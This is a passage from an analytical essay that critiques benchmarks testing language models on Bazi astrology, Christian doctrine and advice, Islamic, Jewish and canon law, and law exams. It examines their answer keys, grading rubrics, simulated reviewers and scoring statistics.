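| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.2% | 42.1% | 47.1% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% | 30.0% |

The plain models did as well with a stranger's chart as with the right one. If the questions all have four options, like those in the published sample, these models beat chance by 9 to 17 points without any useful information from the chart. Chen and Liu report no such control, so their models' smaller margins over chance could easily also come from something other than the chart.

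The system's scores did fall, by 11 to 25 points, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that it "is truly leveraging BaZi theory". The control shows that the system's answers depend on the birth data, but not that the system applies Bazi correctly or that Bazi makes the answers right. A date, time and place of birth can identify a celebrity, so a model may have recognised some of the people and remembered their lives. A wrong birthday also gives the wrong age for any event. Zheng and colleagues cite studies that found no predictive value in astrology, which makes explanations like these more likely. A more informative control would keep the right birthdays and give the system false Bazi rules, because a score that stayed at 55% would show that the rules were not responsible for it.

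Another of the researchers' results suggests that the answer key depends little on the rules. When they added explicit Bazi rules to the plain models' instructions, GPT-5-mini gained 2.9 points, Gemini gained 0.2 and DeepSeek lost 3.4.

They also describe a chart on which the models disagreed about Bazi itself. DeepSeek and Gemini assigned it to one classical pattern and GPT-5-mini to another, which led to opposite conclusions about which elements were favourable. An experienced practitioner could judge whether either classification was sound or both were defensible. Checking the answers against a biography would not show this, since a model could choose the wrong pattern and still guess the person's job.

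### Don't astrologers want their predictions to come true?

A practitioner could object that Bazi readings are meant to be judged by whether they match events. Ms. Ng believes that fate is fixed, and fortune-tellers run a competition in which contestants have to say what happened. On this view, a reading that gets someone's life wrong is a bad Bazi reading, and an evaluator who ignores events is imposing an outside standard.

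This argument has some merit, because practitioners do aim at true predictions. But a false prediction is evidence of a misreading only if correct readings tend to come true. A believer can assume they do, but a grader who assumes it makes her verdict depend on whether Bazi works, which she was trying to avoid. If Bazi doesn't work, she will fail models that followed every rule. Scoring against actual outcomes is a reasonable way to test the tradition, or to find out whether a particular system can predict anything, but a low score doesn't show whether the model or Bazi is at fault.

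A newer benchmark contains both sorts of question. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested six models on 2,492 multiple-choice questions drawn from Bazi texts. On the 1,454 questions about concepts and rules, scores ranged from 71% to 86%. The other 1,038 questions present a chart; 574 ask what the rules imply and 464 ask about events that the source reports. All six models scored lower on the event questions than on the implication questions, by 8.5 to 16.6 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest gap, with 62.5% on implications and 45.9% on events.

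That is roughly what one would expect if knowing the rules is only of limited help in answering questions about people's lives, though the two sets also differ in subject matter. The scores on events are well above those in BaziQA, probably in part because nearly all the chart questions come from four modern or instructional works, and manual writers tend to choose cases in which the reading came true.

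Even the questions about rules lack a proper answer key from practitioners. A DeepSeek model helped extract the material, write the questions and check the answers. Li and Huang report no comprehensive expert review, and the public data do not record which school of Bazi each question follows. They openly describe their scores as agreement with a model-generated key.

### Grading advice by a Christian rubric

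To score well against an adherent key, a model has to sound like a member of the tradition as well as know about it. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, come close to using such a key in their benchmark, FAI-C-ST. They put 807 questions about seven areas of life to 20 models. About 43% of the questions have factual answers, and the rest ask for advice or judgment.

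Automated graders scored the answers by two rubrics. The general one is meant to suit people of many outlooks. For the Christian one, each grader played a Christian expert in one of the seven areas. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Area | Christian rubric | General rubric | Points lost under the Christian rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Happiness | 61 | 82 | 21 |
| Meaning | 55 | 74 | 19 |
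| Finances | 67 | 83 | 16 |
| Relationships | 73 | 84 | 11 |
| Character | 56 | 66 | 10 |
| Health | 75 | 80 | 5 |
| Overall | 61 | 78 | 17 |

Every model scored lower under the Christian rubric, losing marks for how it framed its advice. Skytland and colleagues do not attribute the lower scores to ignorance, since scores on factual questions stayed high.

In one example, a user is struggling to forgive a close friend who hurt them badly and asks what to do. The user doesn't mention religion. A typical answer recommends journaling, seeing a therapist and allowing time, and explains that letting go of resentment often helps the person who forgives. This answer scores well on the general rubric but badly on the Christian one. The answer that scores well on the Christian rubric cites Ephesians 4:32, presents forgiveness as a reflection of God's grace, and suggests prayer and perhaps talking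 to a pastor.

A psychologist with a theology degree and no religious belief could know the verse and explain what Christians have made of it. But if a stranger asked her about a friend, she would probably recommend something like the journal and the therapist, and get a low mark. If the stranger had asked how a Christian should approach forgiveness, she could have written the high-scoring answer as a detached statement. She would know the same things in both cases, so the low mark cannot measure her knowledge.

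Like the psychologist, the models had not been instructed to answer from a Christian perspective. Skytland and colleagues observe that models can produce such answers when asked directly, but leave to future research the question of how much an instruction would raise the scores. Without that experiment, the 31-point fall in the faith score shows that models don't use Christian reasoning unprompted, but it is no evidence that they would do it badly if asked.

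Framing matters even more because of how the benchmark combines marks. It uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the marks and takes a root, so one low mark lowers the score more than it would lower an ordinary average. With three equally weighted criteria, marks of 90, 90 and 30 have an ordinary average of 70 but a geometric mean of about 62. Skytland and colleagues actually give the most weight to how well an answer fits the rubric's worldview. An answer can score highly without quoting the Bible if its reasoning is recognisably Christian, but explicit engagement with Scripture earns extra credit.

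### Is the general rubric any more neutral?

Skytland and colleagues anticipate some of these criticisms, arguing that neutrality is itself a position. In their view, models default to "Procedural Secularism", avoiding theological commitments, putting individual autonomy first and relying on the language of therapy. A general rubric that rewards such answers also reflects a worldview.

A pastor who answered every question from Scripture would presumably lose marks under the general rubric, however well he understood secular counselling, so the general score doesn't measure competence either. The 17-point gap shows that models' usual advice is closer to one outlook than to the other. A church choosing a chatbot might well want to know that, but it would still have to find out whether the chatbot understands Christian doctrine.

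They also reply that the scores are comparative and that a high score doesn't imply endorsement, because they don't assume models have beliefs. But comparing models doesn't settle what a high score means. Grok 4 scored 85 by the general rubric and 63 by the Christian one, while Qwen3 235B scored 83 and 70. Qwen3 may reason better about Christian ethics, or it may just mention God more often. Even if no model believes anything, a grader can still reward answers written the way a believer would write them.

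Finally, some users want guidance from within their faith. Skytland and colleagues suggest that a Christian who asks a serious theological question may feel dismissed if she is told it's a matter of personal belief. That reaction is reasonable, and when her faith is known, a model should be able to help her on that faith's terms. But the user who asked about forgiving a friend might have been a Muslim or an atheist, who would find advice to see a pastor odd. Once the user or the evaluator names the tradition, a grader can check whether the answer is correct within it, and an adherent key is no longer necessary.

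### Creeds, caps and comparisons

Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, presents a benchmark called FMG-BENCH in which many of the 120 scenarios do name a tradition or ask what Christians believe. Chao sorts them by how much room for disagreement Christianity allows:

| Level | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary doctrine | 25 | Are the Father, Son and Spirit three separate gods? |
| Secondary doctrine | 35 | How do infant baptism and believer's baptism compare? |
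| Tertiary doctrine | 25 | Can Christians with different views of the millennium all be faithful? |
| Pastoral application | 35 | A user who may self-harm tonight asks only for a prayer. |

Three automated graders mark each answer on up to five criteria, and the benchmark combines their marks using weights that depend on the scenario. Some errors also cap the total. An answer on primary doctrine that denies creedal orthodoxy (the core beliefs in the historic creeds) cannot score more than 49. For the question about three gods, theological quality counts for 45%, use of evidence for 35%, fairness to other views for 15% and respect for the user's preferences for 5%. Suppose an eloquent answer that endorses three gods gets 80 for theology and 90 for everything else. Its weighted score is 0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 90 = 85.5, which the cap reduces to 49.

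The psychologist should have no trouble here, because the user asks whether *Christians* can treat the three as separate gods, and the creeds rule that out. An answer that says they can is wrong about Christianity, so a severe penalty is reasonable even if the grader is an atheist.

But the cap could also lower her score when her report is accurate. Chao defines the offence as directly contradicting a primary creedal claim, and gives the example of an answer that treats a metaphorical resurrection as a legitimate Christian opinion. That answer misreports what the creeds require. Suppose instead that the psychologist writes, "The creeds require belief in a bodily resurrection, though I don't think it happened." Her report is accurate, but her last five words contradict a creedal claim. A grader who applied the definition literally would cap her score at 49, while a believer who described the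 creeds the same way would keep full marks.

She would do well on secondary doctrine, where the rubric requires a fair account of what Baptists, Catholics or others hold. An answer that misrepresents a named tradition can score at most 74. The pastoral scenarios mostly test something other than correctness within the tradition, such as whether a model sends a suicidal user to emergency help, which matters more than its theology. A single overall score therefore mixes knowledge of Christianity, loyalty to its creeds and ordinary safety.

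Chao acknowledges that the sorting is itself Protestant, and that Catholics and Orthodox Christians regard sacraments and ordination as part of what the Church is. When a scenario is about Catholicism, the rubric penalises an answer that treats defined Catholic dogma as private opinion. This adjustment is sensible, and it shows how hard it would be to write one answer key for "a faithful Christian".

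Chao tested 14 models under four conditions: no instructions, general guidance on handling religious questions, the same guidance with a user's preferences or tradition added, and a version that also asked the model to compare perspectives. On primary doctrine, the average score was 84.5 with no instructions and about 88 with either kind of guidance, but only 84.8 when the model had to compare perspectives. On secondary doctrine, asking for a comparison lowered the average by less than a point.

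An adherent might see the drop as proof that comparison weakens the faith, and part of it may come from graders who disliked seeing a creed treated as one view among several. Their complaint is fair if a model implied that the creeds leave the Trinity open to question, but not if it accurately reported who rejects the doctrine. Other losses came from errors that would bother any grader. Across all scenarios, graders found 54 answers in the comparison condition that attributed positions to sources that never held them, the most common error in that condition. Chao's averages do not separate the two causes.

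### Five clergy, one model

To check the automated graders, Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers: a Southern Baptist pastor, a Roman Catholic theologian, an Eastern Orthodox priest, a Presbyterian pastor and an Assemblies of God chaplain. They marked 30 scenarios for each of the 14 models under all four sets of instructions, which gave 1,680 comparisons between the two panels. The automated graders gave the higher score in 92.3% of these comparisons, and their scores were 9 points higher on average. The gap was largest on primary doctrine, where it averaged 13 points.

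Chao concludes that the benchmark's scores are upper bounds on what reviewers grounded in these traditions would give. That goes too far, because all five reviewers were GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models they marked, and its version of a strict priest may be stricter than most real priests. The five agreed very closely on theological and pastoral quality, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88. This measure resembles kappa but works for more than two graders and for scores on a scale. Chao treats the agreement as a strength, but it may mean that the reviews reflected GPT-5.4's judgment more than the views of the churches, since a real Baptist and a real Catholic would probably disagree about some answers on baptism or the Eucharist.

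The simulated reviewers at least show how much the results depend on who marks the answers. The gap between the panels was 6.5 points for answers without instructions, 9.0 for those with general guidance and 12.3 for comparisons. Compared with no instructions, general guidance raised the automated graders' average by 4.0 points and comparison raised it by 1.8. If the 30 scenarios are typical, guidance would raise the simulated clergy's average by about 1.5 points, and comparison would lower it by about 4.

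Chao calls the exercise a preliminary check and plans to recruit three to five ordained ministers, theologians or chaplains. They would start with the 617 comparisons in which the panels differed by more than 10 points. Their marks should show which panel scores more like real clergy. If the recruits are all believers, however, it will remain unclear how often an answer lost marks for getting Christianity wrong and how often for not sounding Christian.

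## Testing reasoning in religious law

Tests of Islamic law avoid much of this uncertainty, because their answer keys mostly record what a named book, jurist or school holds. A learned atheist can get full marks on them without sounding devout. In February 2026, Elmahjub and colleagues published IslamicLegalBench results for nine models that were available in mid to late 2025. GPT-5 did best, scoring 67.65% after seeing a few worked examples. That score combines 13 kinds of task:

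| Level | Task | Questions | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Name a book's school | 49 | 92% |
| Low | Name its author | 48 | 83% |
| Low | Name its century | 49 | 82% |
| Low | Say whether a book covers a topic | 267 | 94% |
| Low | Say which other jurists a book cites | 83 | 47% |
| Low | Recall a maxim or article | 13 | 62% |
| Moderate | List the conditions for a valid act | 34 | 47% |
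| Moderate | Distinguish similar rules | 21 | 57% |
| Moderate | Explain a provision of a legal code | 57 | 58% |
| High | Give the reason for a ruling | 63 | 78% |
| High | Apply a rule to new facts | 12 | 50% |
| High | Compare jurists or schools | 5 | 60% |
| High | Connect a case to a legal maxim | 17 | 71% |

The levels follow the order in which students of Islamic law traditionally learn. They memorise first, then learn to understand, to apply rules and finally to derive new ones.

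One low-complexity question is which school *al-Fatawa al-Hindiyyah*, a collection of rulings from Mughal India, belongs to (the Hanafi school). In a moderate-complexity question, a man guarantees to bring a debtor to court the next day, promises to pay the 100-dinar debt himself if he fails, and then fails. According to the answer key, Abu Hanifa and his student Abu Yusuf made him pay, while another student, Muhammad al-Shaybani, did so only if the creditor had proved the debt before the guarantee. A high-complexity question quotes an article of the Majalla, the Ottoman civil code, under which the parties' intentions matter more than their words. The model has to apply it to a sale in which the seller may buy the goods back. The law treats this sale as a pledge because the parties intend it to secure a debt.

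Nobody could derive al-Shaybani's condition from general principles, so a model has to recall it from the source text. The Majalla question supplies the principle and names the case, so the model only has to connect them. That requires some reasoning but no prior knowledge of the Majalla.

The 267 questions about whether a book covers a topic probably test very little. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 98% of them right but could name a book's author only 21% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the answer is nearly always yes. Each of the benchmark's 271 source entries concerns a topic in a particular book, and asking whether the book covers that topic would produce almost exactly this many questions. Worked examples raised Llama's score on these questions from 79% to 98%, which would make sense if the examples showed that the answer is usually yes.

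### Five questions that weigh as much as 267

GPT-5 answered 553 of the 718 questions correctly (77%). Its overall score is lower because Elmahjub and colleagues average the 13 task scores equally, regardless of how many questions each task has. This stops the yes-or-no questions from dominating, but it also gives the comparison task, which has only five questions, as much weight as any other. One more correct comparison adds 20 points to that task's score and 1.5 points to the overall score.

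Differences that small affect the findings. Elmahjub and colleagues single out GPT-5 and Qwen3 as the models that improved meaningfully with worked examples, by 2.23 and 1.19 points. GPT-5 got one comparison right without examples and three with them, which adds 3.1 points. Qwen3 went from one to two, which adds 1.5. On the other 12 tasks combined, both models did slightly worse with examples. This gives some support to Elmahjub and colleagues' broader conclusion that a few examples cannot supply missing knowledge of Islamic law.

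The task's official name, cross-school synthesis, also overstates what the task tests. One sample question asks for a contrast between Abu Hanifa and Abu Yusuf, who are both Hanafi authorities, so a model could answer it without knowing anything about another school.

### Results for the nine models

These are the results with worked examples. The columns for moderate and high questions count every question equally.

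| Model | Overall | Hallucination | Moderate correct | High correct | False premises accepted (of 51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.7% | 21.3% | 54% | 72% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 19.2% | 48% | 72% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 27.5% | 46% | 69% | 4 |
| Grok-4 | 61.7% | 27.6% | 44% | 70% | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.2% | 33.8% | 34% | 72% | 31 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.9% | 38.1% | 29% | 65% | 24 |
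| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.8% | 31.7% | 28% | 53% | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.7% | 59.2% | 25% | 42% | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 57.4% | 15% | 39% | 37 |

DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered 70 of the 97 high-complexity questions correctly, but DeepSeek R1 finished 11 to 13 points behind the other two overall. Most of that gap came from questions on bibliography and lists of conditions. The overall ranking would therefore mislead someone who wants to know how well a model reasons about law.

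Elmahjub and colleagues define "hallucination" unusually broadly, to include every incorrect answer and every partly correct answer that contains something invented. The hallucination rate should therefore never be lower than the error rate, but on the 17 questions about maxims, GPT-5 has four wrong answers and only one hallucination. The automated grader evidently did not always follow the rule, so small differences in this column mean little.

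Each false-premise question contains a mistake that the model should correct. One calls *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'*, a major Hanafi book, a Maliki work and asks about its Maliki features. Another states that a marriage needs four male witnesses, when the text requires two, and asks what happens if only three are present. Five models accepted more than 40% of these premises, although the paper's abstract gives the number as six. In 45 of the 51 questions, the mistake concerns a book's school, author or date, so a model may accept the mistake only because it lacks information about the book.

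Models that accepted more false premises tended to have lower overall scores, with a correlation of −0.87. Part of this correlation arises because the false-premise questions count towards four of the 13 task scores and make up about 8.5% of the overall score.

### Do long answers only look competent?

All nine models scored 17 to 38 points higher on the high-complexity questions than on the moderate ones. Elmahjub and colleagues explain this by arguing that models have never learned the exact contents of the classical texts, so they invent conditions when they have to give a list. In their view, models can answer questions about reasons by discussing general principles at length, which "projects competence" without precise knowledge.

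The paper illustrates the argument with two answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the same Hanafi manual. Claude correctly explained why the school generally forbids selling one debt for another, but made mistakes in listing Abu Hanifa's conditions for *salam*, the sale with advance payment. The paper reports this pattern in about 9,605 instances. That figure must count pairs of answers, because nine models answering 209 moderate and high questions, with and without examples, produce only 3,762 answers. One incorrect list is therefore counted once for each related question the model answered correctly.

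Other evidence supports the claim that models lack the texts. Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) introduced IslamicTurathBench in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*. It has 3,465 questions based on 35 works in seven fields of Islamic scholarship, including law. They tested ten systems between December 2025 and March 2026. The systems averaged 84% on questions that came with a passage from the source and 57% on open questions without one. The two sets contain different questions, but a 27-point gap is hard to explain if models already know the books.

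Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that progress requires training models on Islamic legal texts. The passage results suggest that giving a model the right page might also work, though finding that page is harder. Fanar-Sadiq and Islamic-RAG, two systems built for Islamic questions, scored 62% and 59% on the open questions, below GPT-5.1's 68%.

The claim about long answers is weaker, because the marking scheme could produce the same pattern regardless of what Claude understood. A complete answer loses no marks for minor additions. On the sale of debts, the key gives two reasons, usury and uncertainty. Claude gave both and two more, and lost no marks. In the other task, Claude listed *salam* conditions that were not in the key, and the grader counted this against it as a hallucination.

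The key may also be wrong about *salam*. Claude supposedly invented two conditions, that the goods must be available and that the contract must name the place of delivery, but both appear in the *Hidaya*, al-Marghinani's standard twelfth-century Hanafi manual. The *Hidaya* attributes seven conditions to Abu Hanifa, not six, and the seventh is the place of delivery for goods that are costly to carry. It also requires the goods to exist from the day of the contract until the day they are due. Claude did not clearly mention that the parties must state the sum paid, so it may not have deserved full marks, but it was describing real Hanafi law. If other keys have gaps like this, some of the low scores on moderate questions are due to flaws in the benchmark.

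The experts could not have caught this in their checks, because they used the same key. The automated grader agreed with each expert slightly more closely (kappas of 0.78 and 0.84) than the experts agreed with each other.

Gaben and colleagues checked their answer key for mistakes. They ran a trial and picked out 462 questions on which strong models scored badly, two automated graders disagreed, or a passage did not seem to fit. Experts then re-examined these questions and corrected 112. They revised 78 reference answers and changed the correct option in 12 multiple-choice questions. This procedure would probably have caught the *salam* entry, but it can still miss a mistake in the key that the strong models share.

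Another of their results suggests that marking against a key can favour the way models write. Three professors of Islamic studies answered 148 of the questions without looking anything up. They scored 75% on open questions without a passage, but only 63% when they had the passage in front of them. On the same questions, GPT-5.1 scored 67% without the passage and 92% with it. The passage is unlikely to have made the professors understand the subject less well. They may have grown tired, since they had three days for the whole set, or they may have written short answers that left out details in the key. The automated graders had instructions to ignore length but also to reward completeness, which is easier to achieve in a long answer.

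An expert could settle the matter by marking the reasoning itself, which Elmahjub and colleagues did not do. A test that takes less work would ask for the one reason a named book relies on and deduct marks for any others. If models scored much lower on that version, the length of their earlier answers had probably masked gaps in their knowledge.

### When the schools disagree

IslamicLegalBench ties most of its questions to one book, so the book's view is the correct answer even if other schools reject it. This works well if the question names the book, but it cannot show whether a model can distinguish between the schools.

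*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiqhQA, a test of whether models can give the rulings of the four Sunni schools. It has 120 questions, mostly about worship, with each school's answer in English and Arabic, for a total of 960 entries. One question is whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet did so for the Negus, a king of Abyssinia. Hanafi and Maliki jurists regard this as a privilege specific to the Prophet, so they do not prescribe the prayer. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists do prescribe it, because they do not accept that it was a privilege without evidence.

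A model that gave the Hanafi answer four times would get two of the four entries right, and all four on a question where the schools agree. An evaluator could give credit only when a model answers correctly for every school, and report disputed questions separately.

According to Elmahjub and colleagues, GPT-4o was the most accurate of the six models in FiqhQA, with 46% correct in English and 28% in Arabic. It did much better on Hanafi law (56%) than on Maliki law (37%). The weakness in Arabic is surprising because the rulings come from an Arabic encyclopaedia. The two human markers also agreed less about the Arabic answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69) than about the English ones (0.82).

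*IslamicMMLU* criticises FiqhQA for relying on answers written by a single model, which is only partly fair. GPT-4o turned the rulings into questions and answers, but Atif and colleagues had extracted the rulings by hand, and native Arabic speakers checked the results. A bigger worry is that GPT-4o was also tested on FiqhQA and used to mark the answers.

IslamicMMLU is also mostly machine-generated. Several OpenAI models extracted rulings from al-Jaziri's *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools* and wrote the 4,000 questions on law. A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed 213 of them. He approved 207, asked for small changes to three and rejected three, two of which attributed a ruling to the wrong school. If the sample is typical, the full set contains about 56 questions that he would reject.

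Some of these questions name a school and offer the other schools' rulings as wrong options. For example, Shafi'i jurists regard praying the five daily prayers in congregation as a duty of the community, Hanbali jurists as a duty of each individual, and Maliki jurists as recommended. A model that knows the range of opinions but not who held them cannot reliably choose the Shafi'i ruling. The researchers found that models confused schools in this way.

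The evaluation covered 26 models between December 2025 and March 2026. On the 3,200 law questions with a correct answer, Gemini 3 Flash led with 89.1%. GPT-5 scored 83.5% and Llama 4 Maverick 70.3%, well above their overall scores on IslamicLegalBench. Much of the difference must come from the four-option format, because a model only has to recognise the right ruling and can guess correctly a quarter of the time.

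The other 800 law questions name no school, and each option gives a different school's ruling, so every option is correct. The researchers wanted to find out which school a model chooses by default. One question is whether a woman who has been married before may marry without a guardian. The Hanafi answer is that she may. The Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali answers are all that the marriage is invalid, in slightly different words. A model that judges the marriage invalid has to choose among three versions of the same ruling, and its choice may reflect only the wording.

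The reported figures also conflict. GPT-5.1 reportedly chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, yet only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a statistically significant preference after correction for the number of models. Claude's chi-squared, which measures how far the choices depart from an even split, was 16. If GPT-5.1 chose one school for 35.6% of 800 questions, its chi-squared would be at least 48, so its preference should also have been significant. The researchers suggest that Arabic models lean towards Hanafi rulings because Hanafi law predominates in the Gulf, but Emirati law ranked the Hanafi school last of the four until 2025.

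Gaben and colleagues avoid most disagreements by naming a source, author or school in the question. All six law books in IslamicTurathBench are by Shafi'i jurists, and one question asks whether, on the stronger view in that school, a man may appoint one of his wives as his agent to divorce another. Across the benchmark, 32 open questions have several correct answers, and the answer key lists them all, along with the number a model must give. Accepting several answers is fairer than forcing a single one, but the benchmark tests a model's knowledge of Shafi'i law much more thoroughly than its ability to move between schools.

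### Knowing when not to answer

A jurist who does not know the answer is supposed to admit it. Atif and colleagues quote a saying that whoever says "I don't know" has "amassed half of knowledge". To see whether models would abstain, they added a warning to 12 of their questions for each school in each language, 96 in all. They told the model to say "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". In a stricter version, they added that the user would also be imprisoned and fined for any mistake.

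Elmahjub and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash then abstained 90% of the time and was wrong only 1% of the time, which leaves about 9% correct. GPT-4o abstained less and made more confident mistakes. Whether Gemini's behaviour is better depends on how much harm a wrong ruling does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. A model whose chance of being right is p should answer only if:

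p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a right answer gains, the model should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and a refusal scores zero. Over 100 questions, Gemini would score 9 − k, and a model that answered everything and got 46 right would score 46 − 54k. Gemini would score higher once k exceeds about 0.7. It would still be a frustrating adviser, since it refuses nine questions out of ten, and an evaluator should check whether it would have got the refused questions wrong.

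The main score in IslamicLegalBench is the percentage of correct answers, so an abstention counts the same as a mistake. This matters for the 83 questions about which jurists a book cites. GPT-5 got 39 right, hallucinated on 34 and abstained once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 29 right, hallucinated on 20 and abstained on 22. GPT-5 leads by 12 percentage points, but if one point is subtracted for each hallucination, Claude leads 9 to 5. By the researchers' average, no model abstained on more than 4% of questions across the whole benchmark.

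An evaluator can also ask a model how confident it is and compare the reply with the quality of the answer. Gaben and colleagues did this on their open questions and found that GPT-5.1's average confidence was about 25 points higher than its average score. Its confidence still tended to be higher for better answers (rank correlation 0.50), so making it abstain below some level of confidence would remove more bad answers than good ones. Gemini 3 Pro was the more accurate model, but its correlation was only 0.14, so the same rule would remove its answers almost at random.

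### Inheritance cases with checkable steps

Inheritance law is well suited to testing reasoning because each case has definite facts and its answer is a set of shares. QIAS 2025, a competition for research teams, included about 22,000 multiple-choice questions on inheritance. Elmahjub and colleagues say the questions were based on 32,000 fatwas from Islamweb and checked by specialists, and they report that models can reach high accuracy. Each question has six options, so a random guess is right about 17% of the time. The source is Sunni, so the answer key follows Sunni law.

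MAWARITH (2026) goes further by requiring models to set out their reasoning. Gaben and colleagues describe its cases as generated in Arabic, with reasoning and legal justifications that experts have reviewed. A grader can therefore find the step where an answer goes wrong.

Suppose a man dies and leaves a wife, a son, a brother and an estate worth 80,000 dirhams. Under Sunni law, the son excludes the brother, the wife takes an eighth because there is a child, and the son takes the rest.

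| Answer | Wife | Son | Brother | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10,000 | 70,000 | 0 | None |
| First wrong answer | 20,000 | 60,000 | 0 | Gives the wife the quarter due when there is no child |
| Second wrong answer | 10,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 | Does not exclude the brother |

A multiple-choice test would give both wrong answers 0. A grader using a key that includes the steps would take marks off the first answer only for the wife's share. The son's amount is also wrong, but it follows from the same mistake, which should not be penalised twice, and the model was right to give him whatever remained.

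Checking the steps can also expose a correct answer that rests on a false rule. A model might give the brother nothing by applying a rule that brothers never inherit. Its figures are right here but would be wrong if the man had left no son. As with the husband and two sisters, the grader still needs to know which school's rules apply.

### Carrying the designs over to Jewish and canon law

Naming a book, as IslamicLegalBench does, would not always be enough to settle the answer in Jewish law. In the *Shulchan Aruch*, the standard sixteenth-century code, Joseph Karo permits rice at Passover. Printed editions also contain the notes of Moses Isserles, who records that Ashkenazi Jews, those of central and eastern European descent, do not eat it. The answer to "Does the *Shulchan Aruch* permit rice at Passover?" therefore depends on whether the notes count as part of the book. FiqhQA's design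 suits this case better. An evaluator would ask the question once for Jews who follow Karo and once for those who follow Isserles, and give credit only if both answers are right.

Catholic canon law has two official codes, which make a text key easier to write but differ on who can officiate at a wedding. The Latin Church's 1983 code allows a deacon with the proper authority to officiate, while the 1990 code for the Eastern Catholic Churches requires a priest's blessing for the marriage to be valid. In 2016, Pope Francis amended the Latin code to require a priest to officiate if either spouse belongs to an Eastern Church. An evaluator could ask about a deacon officiating at a wedding of two Latin Catholics, then change one spouse to a Ukrainian Greek Catholic, and then move that second wedding back to 2010. The first marriage is valid in this respect and the second is not. The third is harder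 to judge because the Latin code did not yet state this rule expressly, and canon lawyers had to work out how the two codes fitted together.

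## Testing reasoning in legal doctrine

A model could correctly call a wedding between a Latin Catholic and a Ukrainian Greek Catholic invalid because a deacon officiated, but only because it believes that deacons can never officiate. It would then wrongly call a deacon's wedding of two Latin Catholics invalid too. Law teachers face this problem when they mark exams, and many ask students to set out their reasoning in four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion.

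For example, the plaintiff in a Chinese medical malpractice case complained that an expert appraisal was unfair and asked the court to order a new one. The court refused. A short defence of its decision might run as follows:

| Step | In the malpractice case |
|---|---|
| Issue | Should the court order a new appraisal? |
| Rule | Under Article 40 of the Supreme People's Court's provisions on civil evidence, a new appraisal needs a ground such as a serious breach of procedure or an opinion that clearly lacks a sufficient basis. |
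| Application | The plaintiff is unhappy with the appraisal but has shown no such ground. |
| Conclusion | The court may refuse. |

A model could reach the same conclusion by claiming that expert appraisals are always final. That misstates the law, and it would lead the model to wrongly reject a later plaintiff who could prove a serious breach of procedure. Or the model could state Article 40 correctly but misapply it by saying that this plaintiff had already accepted the appraisal. As with the inheritance cases, a grader has to check the steps to catch either mistake.

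Some evaluators test the steps separately. The 2026 survey *LLM Agents in Law* lists a 2023 benchmark that sorts 162 tasks into six types of reasoning based on this scheme. A program scores the answers by fixed rules. This scoring is cheap and consistent, but it can't show whether a model can join the steps into an argument.

### Law exams

In *LEXam* (2025), Fan, Ni and colleagues tested models on complete answers. Their benchmark has 7,537 questions, 2,841 of them open, from 340 exams at the University of Zurich covering Swiss, European and international law. Each open question comes with a professor's reference answer and guidance on the expected reasoning, such as which issues to spot and which rules to recall and apply. Automated graders compare the model's answer with the professor's. GPT-5 scored highest of 35 models, averaging 70.2 out of 100.

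A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without judging every legal statement in it correctly. In one experiment, each question listed five legal statements, and the model had to choose the option that correctly sorted the true from the false. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.6% right with four options and 35.6% when the options covered all 32 possible combinations. A model that could judge all five statements correctly would do equally well either way, but with only four options, a model can often eliminate the wrong ones after judging two or three statements. If Gemini judged the statements independently, a score of 35.6% would mean it was right about each one roughly 81% of the time and made about one legal error per question.

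### From exams to cases

In *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, Corbo (2026) recounts that GPT-4 passed the American bar exam with a higher average than human candidates. An exam question usually supplies only the facts a candidate needs, while in a real dispute the parties disagree about which facts matter. In *LegalScope*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that do well on exams also do well on disputes that courts have decided.

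Their benchmark has 861 exam questions: 603 from the United States, 94 from China, 86 from the United Kingdom and 78 from Australia. One English question asks which courts can give permission to appeal against a decision of the Court of Appeal. The answer is the Court of Appeal itself and the Supreme Court. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 grades each answer against a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 4, and the researchers convert the grades to a scale of 0 to 100.

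The other half of the benchmark comes from 138 legal issues in 56 Chinese judgments, including the malpractice case. The researchers removed names and other identifying details, and practising lawyers reviewed the material. For each issue, the model must support the court's treatment in one prompt and oppose it in another, which makes 276 prompts. In each response, it writes one paragraph on the facts and the dispute, and another applying the law. It may not search online or add facts. The prompts leave out the authorities the court cited, so the model has to recall suitable ones.

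The same automated grader scores these answers on three criteria and averages them:

| Criterion | What the grader asks | Average of 28 models |
|---|---|---|
| Citation relevance | Does the cited law address the issue, and does the answer explain what it establishes? | 66.9 |
| Constraint extraction | Does the answer keep to the assigned side, the supplied facts and the task? | 79.3 |
| Argument validity | Does the conclusion follow from the law and the facts? | 72.6 |

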